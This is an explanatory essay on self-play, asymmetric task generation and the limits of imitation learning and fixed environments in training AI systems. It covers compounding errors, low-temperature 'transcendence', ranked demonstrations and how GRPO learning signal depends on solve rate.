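# Self-play and self-generated tasks as a source of learning beyond human demonstrations and fixed environments

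## The argument in five premises, and the terms it needs

In self-play, an AI system learns from practice it generates itself. In the oldest form, a program learns a game by playing against copies of itself. In a newer form, a program writes problems and then tries to solve them. People no longer have to supply examples of good play or keep inventing harder exercises, and many researchers have concluded that such a system could keep improving for as long as it has computing power. That conclusion depends on several separate premises, some of which are much more likely to be true than others.

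Self-play is nearly as old as machine learning. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Arthur Samuel's work of 1959, and *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) places Samuel's checkers-learning program at the start of a long tradition of testing machine learning on board games. Tesauro's own program, TD-Gammon, started with random settings and learned backgammon solely by playing against itself. It reached a strong intermediate level when given only a raw description of the board. *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* reports that it came extremely close to the best human players once Tesauro added hand-made features (quantities that human experts use to evaluate a position).

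OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play* (2017) made a general argument for self-play, based on simulated robots that wrestled and played ball games against each other. Their goals were simple, such as pushing the opponent out of a sumo ring, yet they learned to tackle, duck and fake. The paper argued that a designer could build a separate task to teach each skill, but the robots' behaviour would then never be more complex than the problems a designer can pose.

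Investors are now putting large sums behind the argument. In April 2026, Ineffable Intelligence, the London company of former Google DeepMind researcher David Silver, raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion. Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (2026) describes this as Europe's largest seed round ever. City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup* quotes Silver comparing human data to a fossil fuel and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable one.

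### A program that learns checkers

The *policy* of a program learning checkers is its rule for choosing what to do next. It assigns a probability to every legal move in each position. In a position with three legal moves, for example, these might be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Learning means changing these probabilities, and because a single neural network produces them all, they change for a vast number of positions at once. A language model also has a policy, but its moves are pieces of text.

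The *environment* the program acts in consists of the positions that can arise, the rules for getting from one to the next, and the *reward*, a number that scores the outcome (here +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss). The opponent is also part of the environment, because its replies help determine which position the program faces next. Changing the opponent therefore changes the environment, even if the board and rules stay the same. A *fixed environment* is one whose range of variation stays the same throughout training, such as one with a single unchanging opponent or the same thousand set positions.

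One way to train the program is to give it *demonstrations*, which are records of how a human or some other expert played. *Imitation* then shifts the policy towards what the expert did. If the expert chose the third move in our position, that move's probability rises from 0.2 and the probabilities of the other two fall. This happens regardless of whether the move was good or who won the game, so the program copies the expert's mistakes as readily as their good moves.

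*Reinforcement learning* is learning by trial and error from reward. The program plays whole games with its current policy, trying the third move about one time in five, and then makes the moves of won games somewhat more likely and those of lost games less likely. A single game doesn't reliably show which moves were good, since the winner may have played badly for half of it. But over many games, helpful moves appear in wins more often than useless ones. That difference is the *learning signal*, the information in an outcome that the program can use to improve its policy. If the program wins every game whatever it does, good and careless moves earn the same +1, so it can't tell them apart.

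A *verifier* has to judge the result of each game or task. In checkers, the rules determine the winner (a player who cannot move loses), so the verifier can be a few lines of code. In mathematics, it can be a proof checker, such as the compiler for Lean, a programming language for writing machine-checkable proofs. There is no equally exact test for an essay or a business plan, so the verifier may be another model that rates them.

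In *symmetric self-play*, a program plays against a copy of itself, either the current version or one saved earlier in training, so its opponent gets stronger as the program does.

In *asymmetric self-play*, a *proposer* composes checkers problems, such as forcing a win from a given position within five moves, and a *solver* attempts them. One model may play both roles, or two models may divide them. If the solver tries a problem eight times and succeeds twice, its *solve rate*, written p, is 0.25. A proposer rewarded only for problems with a solve rate above 0 and below 1 has to change its problems as the solver improves, because those the solver learns to solve every time no longer earn reward. Bailey and colleagues, who call the proposer a Conjecturer, date this arrangement to work on navigation and control from 2017 and 2018.

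### The five premises

With these terms the argument fits in a few lines.

1. A learner that copies demonstrations ends near what they contain.
2. A fixed environment stops giving a learning signal once the learner has solved it, and gives none on tasks that are out of reach.
3. A learner that supplies its own opponents or tasks can always have one at the edge of its ability.
4. Something other than a human can judge success on these opponents or tasks, and judge it correctly.
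5. Getting better at them makes the learner better at what we want.

The conclusion is that only computing power and model capacity (roughly, how much the network can represent) limit the learning.

The premise about copying looks plausible for checkers, since a program that reproduces the moves of club players should play like a club player. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) make a similar claim about AI in general, that imitation alone "likely cannot" reach superhuman intelligence across many important topics. They add that developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system, and that existing records don't contain theorems nobody has found yet.

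Premise 2, on fixed environments, has two halves, and a frozen opponent illustrates both. A program that plays a frozen beginner soon wins every game and has nothing left to learn from, while one that plays a frozen champion loses every game and learns just as little from a constant reward of −1. The second half is what worries people who train language models on hard problems. Bailey and colleagues observe that standard reinforcement learning fails on a sufficiently difficult problem because reward is rare or never comes.

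Premises 1 and 2 give the reason to try self-play, but the conclusion does not strictly need them. If copying could carry a learner far past its teachers, self-play might still work just as well, and copying would simply be an alternative. The conclusion depends on the other three premises, which must all hold together throughout training.

Premise 3 holds almost automatically for a symmetric game. A program that plays its own current copy will win about as often as it loses, draws aside, whether it is a novice or a master. OpenAI even wrote that self-play always keeps the environment at the right difficulty. There is no such guarantee when a proposer sets problems for a solver, because the proposer may fail to find problems at the edge of the solver's ability. The premise also assumes that practice at the edge of a learner's ability improves that ability. A learner can face a perfectly matched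 opponent for a very long time without improving, as happens to many amateur chess players.

Premise 4 requires that the judging be done without humans and that it be correct. Silver and Sutton argue that if a person scores each move by how sensible it looks, the learner can never discover a strategy that the person fails to appreciate. As an example of what is possible without human judges, they give AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, which started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proof system.

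Bailey and colleagues point out that a fully general proposer would have to invent an entire environment for the solver, including the reward. Their proposer writes only theorem statements, and Lean's compiler, which already existed, does the judging. Without such a compiler, the requirement that judging be correct becomes very demanding, because the learner will get better at whatever the verifier wrongly accepts. Its scores will keep rising as it does, so this failure is harder to spot than a learner that has stalled.

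Premise 5 connects the practice to its purpose. We presumably want a checkers program to beat new opponents, but it could become expert at exploiting the habits of its own copy without getting any closer to that. For example, OpenAI's wrestlers developed policies so closely fitted to particular opponents that they failed against new ones, until the researchers trained each wrestler against several opponents, including policies from earlier in training.

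The same project also produced evidence for the premise. A simulated sumo wrestler that had never experienced wind in training stayed upright when the researchers applied wind-like forces to it, while agents that had only learned to walk fell over immediately. So skill learned through self-play can transfer to a different task. But keeping one's balance in wind is fairly similar to keeping it in a sumo match, and the argument needs transfer to much less similar tasks.

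### Three claims that people run together

Silver says his company aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", as reported in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. That phrase contains three claims that are easy to conflate but need separate evidence: that self-play can pass human level, that it can continue without limit, and that it can do so in any domain.

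The most modest of these claims is that self-play can pass human level, and a single example would establish it. Silver and Sutton list backgammon, Go, chess, poker and Stratego among the board and card games in which reinforcement learning through self-play has equalled or exceeded human performance, and in 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games. For this claim, the premises have to hold in only one domain, and only up to a level slightly above the best human player. Nothing about the game changes at the best human's level, so it would be odd if learning always stopped just short of it.

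Learning without limit requires much more. A version of TD-Gammon close to the level of the top human players stopped improving after about 1.5 million games against itself. The argument's conclusion allows for limits of model capacity, and that network was tiny, with 80 units in its middle layer, so this result does not refute the argument. But it shows that a halt in progress is hard to interpret. To find the cause, researchers can enlarge the network, add computing power and see whether learning resumes. If it doesn't, one of the premises has failed.

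Checkers also has a finite number of positions, so there is a best way to play it, and a program that has found that way cannot improve. Literally endless learning therefore requires a supply of tasks that never runs out, and mathematics is the obvious candidate. Silver and Sutton call the scalability of AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess, "potentially unlimited". Bailey and colleagues write that in principle nothing bounds self-play, but they add that with language models it reaches plateaus, where more computing power brings almost no improvement.

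*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) proves a condition under which the growth continues in mathematics. It models theorems as points in a network, with links between neighbouring ones. A prover proves theorems, and a conjecturer finds new ones for it by moving at random along the links. The set of proved theorems can then grow exponentially if the network is well connected, which means roughly that no large region is joined to the rest by only a few weak links. The result supports the argument, but it depends on whether mathematics has this structure and on assumptions about how training affects the prover.

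Silver and Sutton concede that the game-playing systems never moved beyond simulation, where problems are closed and rewards exact, to the real world, where problems are open-ended and rewards seem ill-defined. To extend learning to any domain, they propose taking rewards from measurable consequences in the world. For example, a health assistant could learn from the user's resting heart rate, and a Spanish-teaching system could learn from the user's exam results.

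This would spare a human from judging every answer, but the measurement may not track what the user wanted. A language tutor could raise a student's exam marks without teaching them to hold a conversation. Silver and Sutton would let users correct the reward during learning, and they expect a little of this feedback to guide a lot of autonomous learning. That may well work, but it brings back human judgment, which the learner can do without according to premise 4.

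## What limits a learner that copies human demonstrations

A program that learns checkers by copying club players' games should end up playing like a club player. The main reason to expect this is that imitation training minimises the program's error in predicting the players' moves, and that error doesn't depend on who wins.

### The best possible copy

Each time the expert makes a move, the training procedure looks up the probability that the program's policy gave to that move. The *loss* is the negative logarithm of this probability. A move with probability 1 costs nothing, a move with probability 1/2 costs one bit, and a move with probability 1/4 costs two. The average loss over the expert's moves is the *cross-entropy*. If the expert plays move a with probability p(a) and the program plays it with probability q(a), the cross-entropy splits into two parts:

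H(p, q) = −Σ p(a) log q(a) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) is the expert's *entropy*, which measures how unpredictable the expert is. The program's learning cannot change it. D(p‖q) is the *divergence* of the program from the expert, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. So the program reaches the lowest possible loss only when it plays every move exactly as often as the expert does.

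Training a program to predict an expert's moves can penalise it for playing better than the expert. Suppose the expert, in a position with three legal moves, plays them 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and only the third move wins. A perfect copy of the expert has an average prediction loss of 1.16 bits. A much stronger program, which plays the winning move 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, has a loss of 5.98 bits, so training would make it play the other two moves more often. In Go, the self-taught AlphaGo Zero beat a network trained on human games even though that network predicted human moves better.

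Adding more experts doesn't remove the cap. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) consider a learner that copies several experts, each equally likely to have supplied the move in any position. The best copy plays every move with the average of the experts' probabilities. Its expected score is the average of their scores, which can't exceed the best expert's score. The proof assumes unlimited data and a learner that can fit any function, so a real copy would normally score below that average.

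### How mistakes compound

On a long task, a learner that copies an expert can perform much worse than the expert. For example, suppose a program learns to drive from recordings of a careful driver. The recordings show many hours in the middle of the lane and almost none with two wheels off the road. A small steering error takes the program into a situation the recordings don't cover, where it is more likely to make another error that takes it further from the road.

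Suppose a program that copies an expert errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert meets, the task lasts T steps, and the loss at each step is between 0 and 1. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the program's total loss can then exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. One factor of T comes from the T chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the up to T steps that mistake can spoil. Doubling the length of the task can therefore quadruple this excess. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of T and T²ε, since the excess can't be more than 1 per step.

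Here is what this means for a program that makes one mistake in a thousand steps while it is on the road:

| Length of the task | Steps lost if it recovers at once | Steps lost if it never recovers | Ross and Bagnell's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

At the same error rate, a driving program loses one step of a long drive if it can get back on the road, and more than a third of the drive if it can't.

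*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger. The program drives, and the expert then labels the situations it got into with the action the expert would have taken. The program trains on these labels together with the original demonstrations, and the cycle repeats. The extra loss now grows as uTε, where u is the most loss that one mistake can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to the length of the task. But DAgger needs an expert throughout training, and the aim is still to do what the expert would do.

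Later theory makes the quadratic growth look less inevitable. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses imitation with the logarithmic loss described above. It assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and that the learner can represent this expert exactly and uses one policy for every step. The learner's shortfall relative to the expert then grows at most linearly with the length of the task, and doesn't grow at all if the total reward at stake stays the same. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, learners did no worse on longer tasks. However, quadratic growth can be unavoidable when the expert's choices vary at random.

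A language model probably can't represent its experts exactly, since they are the millions of people who wrote its training text. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) treats training a language model to predict the next piece of a text as a special case of imitation. It finds that errors can build up again when the model can't represent the source of its data. Better algorithms can reduce this problem, but there is a fundamental limit to what efficient ones can achieve.

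Current language models get worse as tasks get longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave models the full plan and all the knowledge they needed, so they only had to carry out the steps. Accuracy still fell on longer tasks, and models were more likely to make mistakes when their earlier output contained mistakes, much as with the drifting car. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on building 3D worlds in code, where one event has to set off the next. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 (run in the coding tool Claude Code) scored about a fifth as well on 13-step chains as on short ones.

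This is weak evidence about imitation, though, because developers also train such models by reinforcement learning, so copying may not be the cause. Success rates would also fall on longer tasks even if one mistake never made later ones more likely. At 90% reliability per step, a 13-step chain succeeds about a quarter of the time.

### Averaging out mistakes

Demonstrations usually come from many people, who often make different mistakes. Suppose 40% of a crowd of weak chess players find the best move in some position, while the other 60% split evenly among six bad moves. A program that learns these probabilities and copies them faithfully plays the best move 40% of the time. But if it always plays the most likely move instead, it finds the best one every time, which no player in the crowd does.

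These two programs differ in their *sampling temperature*. At temperature 1, a program draws its moves with the probabilities it learned. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the likeliest moves, and close to 0 the program nearly always plays its first choice, which amounts to a vote among the players it copied. The proof that a copy can't beat the best expert applies only at temperature 1. Zhang and colleagues also prove that if always playing the first choice is better than every expert, a copy with a low enough temperature beats them all.

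To test this, they trained networks to predict the next character in written records of games from Lichess, an online chess server. The networks were not given the board or the rules. One network trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. Each played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move within five tries.

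At a temperature of 0.001, the first two networks both reached a rating of around 1500. The one that had learned from the weakest players was rated about 500 points above the best of them. The third network didn't surpass the players it had learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a 1500 player who makes random errors, while a 1500 player isn't simply a 2000 player who makes random errors. They support this with their finding that players' choices in common positions varied less as the rating limit rose. I find this explanation plausible, but the pattern comes from only three networks, and the measure leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely recur.

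Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that lowering the temperature acts like a vote that removes occasional blunders.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed a more extreme case in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, using simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places. Each expert knew only 20% of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. A language model trained on text from 100 of them answered over 80% of questions correctly, because the experts agreed on the truth more often than on any particular falsehood.

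The vote goes wrong when people share a mistake. If the 60% of chess players who miss the best move all choose the same wrong one, the low-temperature program plays that move every time and does worse than the faithful copy. A vote also cannot produce a move that nobody plays. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. The gain also comes only once, because a program that always plays its first choice produces games with no disagreement left to average out.

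### Learning from ranked demonstrations

A learner can also use demonstrations to infer the demonstrator's goal, and then try to achieve it better than the demonstrator did. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) did this in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* with T-REX, a method that needs demonstrations ranked from worst to best.

T-REX first trains a neural network to assign a reward to every situation, so that better demonstrations get higher totals. If the network gives demonstrations i and j the totals R(i) and R(j), the predicted probability that j is the better one is

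P(j better than i) = exp R(j) / (exp R(i) + exp R(j))

With totals of 3 and 5, for example, this is 0.88. Training adjusts the rewards until the predictions match the ranking. A second program then learns by reinforcement learning, using the inferred reward instead of the real one.

For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues took 12 demonstrations from a partly trained program and hid the score on the screen. T-REX, which learns from ranked demonstrations, beat the best demonstration in seven of the games. It scored 221 in Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32, and 32,346 in Q*bert, where the best scored 800. A method that copied the same demonstrations did worse than their average in every game. T-REX also beat the best score by human novices in three of five games. Even when online workers ranked the demonstrations from videos and got between 63% and 88% of pairs right,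 T-REX beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

A learner that starts from demonstrations can end up with a strategy that appears in none of them. In Q*bert, for example, the program learned to score repeatedly by getting an enemy to jump off the edge of the board. But it found this strategy through 50 million frames of trial and error, and copying alone would not have led to it. The method needs an environment to practise in and someone or something to rank the attempts, and the ranking provides information about success that demonstrations alone lack.

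The inferred reward is also only a guess when play is better than any of the demonstrations, and it can be wrong. In Pong, T-REX came to favour long games without a clear winner. In Hero, it scored zero, while the best demonstration scored 13,235.

### Combining what different people know

One checkers expert may be strong in openings and another in endgames. A program that copies each in their stronger phase can beat both, even if neither makes random mistakes. Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two experts, this requires each to supply, on the whole, more of the demonstrations in the situations they handle better. Lawyers, for example, probably write more about law than other people do.

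They tested the idea by dividing their fictional facts into 5,000 areas of expertise. Each simulated expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but wrote mostly about the areas they knew. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect.

Questions that no single expert can answer are harder for a learner that copies experts. One expert may know which town a person comes from, and another which country the town is in, but neither knows the person's country. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on single facts of this kind and on 80,000 examples that combined two facts from one expert's area. On questions that required facts from two areas, the model got 34% right, compared with 20% for simple statistical shortcuts. When it wrote down the intermediate fact first, it got over 60% right.

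These answers were new in that no expert knew them, though the training data contained both facts behind each one. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills. The model also needed many examples of how to combine facts, and individual experts can supply only a limited number.

### Whether human data is running out

Silver and Sutton argue that the supply of useful human data in mathematics, coding and science is nearly exhausted. They also argue that systems built around human data in these fields "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge", however much data they have.

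On the supply of human data, they write that progress from such data alone is "demonstrably slowing", but they give no figures. Scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss falls as its size and training data grow, provide some support for this. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* notes that these laws show diminishing returns in predicting the next piece of text.

But a small gain in accuracy on each step can make a large difference on a long task. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, that rises to 693 steps. So the loss can improve more and more slowly while the tasks a model can finish get much longer. It is also hard to tell from the models of 2026 how capable human data alone would have made them, because their developers combine it with reinforcement learning.

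Silver and Sutton state the claim about a ceiling too strongly, since Abreu and colleagues' model answered questions that none of its experts could. The claim is much more convincing for errors that everyone shares. Silver and Sutton imagine a system that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago and might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. One that learned from people 300 years ago might have used Newtonian mechanics. Averaging over more authors from the same period wouldn't have helped, because they agreed with each other. People got past these ideas by testing them against the world.

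Premise 1 therefore holds only in a loose form. A learner that copies can become much better than its best demonstrator, but its knowledge still comes from the demonstrators as a group and from whatever it can work out by combining what they know. It's unclear how much this limits a learner in mathematics. Every theorem follows from axioms that are already in textbooks, so in principle a learner could get very far by combining known facts. But it would have to find the right combination among a vast number of useless ones, and demonstrations only show how people have searched so far.

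Copying may be the best way to begin, even if it limits how far a learner can go. Silver and Sutton accept that human data gave language models a far wider range of abilities than earlier game-playing systems had, and their example, AlphaProof, started from human proofs. Demonstrations help by showing a learner where to explore. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares them to waypoints along the shortest path through a maze, which save the learner from exploring the rest.

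Suppose a task requires ten correct choices in a row, each from ten options. A learner that chooses at random succeeds about once in 10 billion attempts, so reinforcement learning has almost no successes to learn from. If copying demonstrations has taught the learner to make each choice correctly half the time, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. That is still poor, but it gives reinforcement learning some successes to learn from.

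This head start matters more for some tasks than others. A checkers program that plays against a copy of itself gets a learning signal even while both play at random, but a theorem prover that tries random strings of symbols gets almost none, because such strings almost never prove a theorem.

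## Why a fixed environment runs out of learning signal

A learner that starts from demonstrations can keep improving by trial and error, but in an environment that never changes it may soon reach the best possible score. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a one-player version of Go, in which the player places black stones on an empty 19 by 19 board to surround as much territory as possible. The solution is to place stones all along the edge, which takes 72 stones and encloses the other 289 points. Once a program has found this solution, further practice can't improve its play.

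Leibo and colleagues then add a second player, who places a white stone after each black one. The white stones now block the black ones, and the game becomes ordinary Go, which people have studied for thousands of years without exhausting it. The board is the same in both games, so the opponent makes the difference. (An opponent isn't always enough, of course. Two people can exhaust noughts and crosses in an afternoon.)

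In 2019, Leibo and colleagues thought that much of AI research was limited by its environments. Researchers had built elaborate 3D worlds in which programs learned to find their way through mazes or forage over rough ground. The programs became good at these tasks, but each world could teach them only so much. To go further, they needed another world, and designing one is about as laborious as making a video game. Leibo and colleagues call this need for large numbers of interesting environments "the problem problem".

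### What counts as fixed

In *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) argue that building one world with many adjustable settings only postpones the problem. They call an environment static if its "factors of variation form a constant set throughout the course of training". Factors of variation are whatever can differ from one round of practice to the next, such as the layout of a maze.

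Under this definition, an Atari game that starts the same way every time is fixed. So is NetHack, a dungeon game with settings for its appearance, layout, rules and rewards. A program may face a different dungeon in every round, but the designers chose the range of possible dungeons before training began.

Jiang and colleagues give the example of a virtual assistant that learns to use the web in a simulation. The simulation may produce a huge variety of pages, but the assistant will never practise on a kind of page that the simulation's designers left out. Better exploration can make the assistant visit rare pages more often, but it can't add new kinds of page. They conclude that learning in such a simulator will eventually plateau, although with enough settings this could take a very long time.

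In self-play Go, the environment changes even though the rules stay the same, because it includes a changing opponent.

The definition is useful only when applied to the range of situations that a training procedure actually draws on, which in self-play shifts as the program improves. Read literally, the definition would make even self-play a fixed environment, because the set of all possible Go opponents is constant. Jiang and colleagues note that one could describe all possible environments as a single enormous one.

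### How the signal depends on the solve rate

According to Premise 2, a learner gains nothing from a task while it always fails or once it always succeeds. For pass-or-fail tasks, this follows from a short calculation, which *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) carries out for a very simple learner.

Suppose the learner has to choose between two options, only one of which is right. Its network produces a number u, called a *logit*, and the learner picks the right option with probability

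p = 1 / (1 + e^−u)

This p is the learner's solve rate. It is 0.5 when u is 0, about 0.01 when u is −4.6, and about 0.99 when u is 4.6. The *gradient* of the solve rate is the amount by which p rises per unit of a very small increase in u:

dp/du = p(1 − p)

On average, reinforcement learning changes u in proportion to this gradient. The gradient peaks at 0.25 when the solve rate is 0.5, falls to about 0.01 at solve rates of 0.01 and 0.99, and is zero at 0 and 1.

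The learner gets a reward only when it chooses the right option, which it does with probability p. Each success raises u in proportion to 1 − p, because a learner that is nearly always right has little left to correct. *No Regrets* (2024) similarly interprets p as the chance of a positive learning experience and 1 − p as the room for improvement.

Demonstrations don't have this weakness at low solve rates because an expert shows the right option every time, so the factor p disappears and only 1 − p remains. At a solve rate of 0.001, each demonstration therefore moves u about a thousand times as far as an average attempt. If this simple learner improves in small steps of the same kind, it needs about 128 times as many steps to get from 0.001 to 0.5 by trial and error as with demonstrations. Starting from 0.1, it needs only about four times as many.

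Real learners practise many tasks with one network, which can make plateaus worse. Schaul and colleagues analysed a learner whose two tasks share part of a network, so that progress on one can set back the other. The learner often mastered one task while its solve rate on the other fell close to zero. It then made almost no progress for a long time before it began to learn the other task. In simulations with eight tasks, learners went through several such plateaus, each taking exponentially longer to overcome than the one before. A flat learning curve therefore doesn't prove that an environment has run out of learning signal, because the signal may just be extremely weak.

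Researchers often use p(1 − p), where p is the learner's solve rate, to measure how much a learner can gain from a task. *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023) gives a theoretical justification for a simple learner, but *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) cautions that this result depends on strong assumptions. *Knapsack RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead approximates the expected improvement as p(1 − p)², which is highest at a solve rate of one third. It is therefore unclear exactly which difficulty is best, but both measures fall to zero at solve rates of 0 and 1, which is enough for premise 2.

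### Learning from groups of attempts

Many developers train language models with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two succeed. If a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.25. Each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it, so training makes the successful answers more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

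A group of eight attempts therefore teaches the model something only if the results are mixed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of this is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

| Solve rate | Gradient, p(1 − p) | Chance of mixed results in 8 attempts | Average number of attempts until results are mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 3 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 10 |
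| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 100 |
| 0.001 or 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 1,000 |

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts learns nothing from it in 92% of groups of eight attempts. Larger groups help, but Li and colleagues calculate that a 90% chance of mixed results on such a problem takes 229 attempts. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, calculate that most groups provide no learning signal when the solve rate is below 8.3% for groups of eight, 4.2% for groups of sixteen and 2.1% for groups of thirty-two. Doubling the number of attempts therefore only halves the threshold, and no number of attempts is enough if the solve rate is zero.

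The usual form of GRPO also divides each difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives rare successes more weight. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for large groups, the average update is then proportional to the square root of p(1 − p), which falls more slowly than p(1 − p) as the solve rate p approaches 0 or 1. At a solve rate of 0.01, the square root is still a fifth of its maximum, while p(1 − p) is 4% of its maximum. But a group in which every attempt fails still contributes nothing to the update.

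In practice, many problems in a fixed set end up giving no learning signal because the model solves them either every time or never. Li and colleagues trained a language model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) on a fixed set of 17,917 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. By the end, the model solved 8,676 problems on all eight attempts and 3,793 on none, so only about 30% still produced mixed results.

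The calculation for a single task leaves out what the model learns from other tasks. Early in training in the same experiment, the model failed all eight attempts at up to 95% of the problems in a batch. By the end, it consistently failed only 21% of the whole set. It must have learned things from the problems it could solve that helped it solve many of the others. A task that gives no signal now may therefore give one later, provided the learner can still improve on something related.

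Li and colleagues also tried to get the model to solve the hardest problems by moving attempts from easy problems to hard ones, giving some hard problems as many as 93 attempts. Without increasing the total number of attempts, this raised the model's average scores on mathematics and science tests by about two points. But the number of problems it never solved fell only from 3,793 to 3,596.

### Memorised answers

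A fixed set of tasks can also stop providing a learning signal because the learner memorises the answers. A program that keeps practising on the same thousand checkers positions could memorise the winning moves for each one. Its solve rate would rise to 1 and the learning signal would disappear, even if it played badly from any other position. Its practice scores would match those of a program that had mastered the game, so telling the two apart would require testing them on new positions.

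In his doctoral thesis, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), Jiang writes that reinforcement learners easily *overfit*, adapting to the environments they practise in and doing worse elsewhere. Randomly varying the environment makes memorisation harder, but Jiang argues that as the number of possible variations grows, the useful ones can become very unlikely to come up. In his experiments with a simulated racing car, for example, randomly generated tracks had few sharp turns, so a learner that had mastered ordinary bends would rarely practise difficult ones, although the simulator could produce them.

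A learner can also stop collecting useful experience. Jiang and colleagues imagine a shopping assistant that finds good deals on Amazon. It visits Amazon more often, gets better at using the site and earns more reward there, until it never looks anywhere else. Other shops may have much better offers, but the assistant no longer collects the experience it would need to find them.

Repeated practice on the same demonstrations may have a similar effect on language models. Aphale and Liu had a small model copy worked solutions to 5,000 programming problems, going through the set between 1 and 5.8 times. They then trained each version by reinforcement learning on other problems. More copying raised the share of test problems solved on the first try from 15% to 19%, but made the later training less successful. With ten tries per problem, the version that had copied least peaked at 81% during reinforcement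 learning, while the version that had copied most peaked at 48%.

Aphale and Liu attribute this to a loss of variety, since a model that gives almost the same answer eight times will rarely produce a group with both correct and incorrect answers. During reinforcement learning, the first-try success rate of the most heavily trained version fell to 2%. At that rate, about 85% of groups provide no learning signal. A larger model, whose success rate was at least 35% before reinforcement learning, did not collapse this way.

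This fits the calculation, but it doesn't show that a lack of mixed groups started the decline. The version that collapsed began at 19%, well above the 8.3% threshold, so something else must have pushed it down first. Aphale and Liu also changed how the model copied, to make its answers more varied. This version began reinforcement learning with a 60% success rate and then did worst, peaking at 21% in ten tries. A model can have a high average and still get no mixed groups, for example if it always solves 60% of its tasks and never solves the rest.

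### Whether a rich environment can last forever

Some fixed environments, such as mathematics and the physical world, seem rich enough for a learner to keep learning without an opponent or anyone to set it new tasks. Mathematics has endless unsolved problems, and nobody is close to understanding everything in the physical world.

A learner can't use material that is far beyond its ability. Jiang and colleagues distinguish between *improvability*, meaning the learner doesn't yet fully succeed, and *learnability*, meaning it can efficiently learn to do better. A famous unsolved conjecture is improvable, but a theorem prover with a one-in-a-billion chance of proving it would almost never get a reward to learn from.

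A language model can learn from a problem it almost never solves if it is given part of the solution. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) describes a method that gives the model the beginning of a known solution and lets it complete the rest. The method adjusts the length of this beginning to keep the success rate in a useful range, and it made many such problems learnable. It can't be used on an unsolved conjecture, because there is no known solution to start from.

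A better version of the objection is that mathematics has problems at every level, so some must always be at the edge of the learner's ability. This is true, so premise 2 is too strong if it says that every fixed environment eventually has no signal anywhere. But the learner still has to find those problems. If one problem in a thousand is at a useful level and the learner picks at random, it will waste about 99.9% of its attempts.

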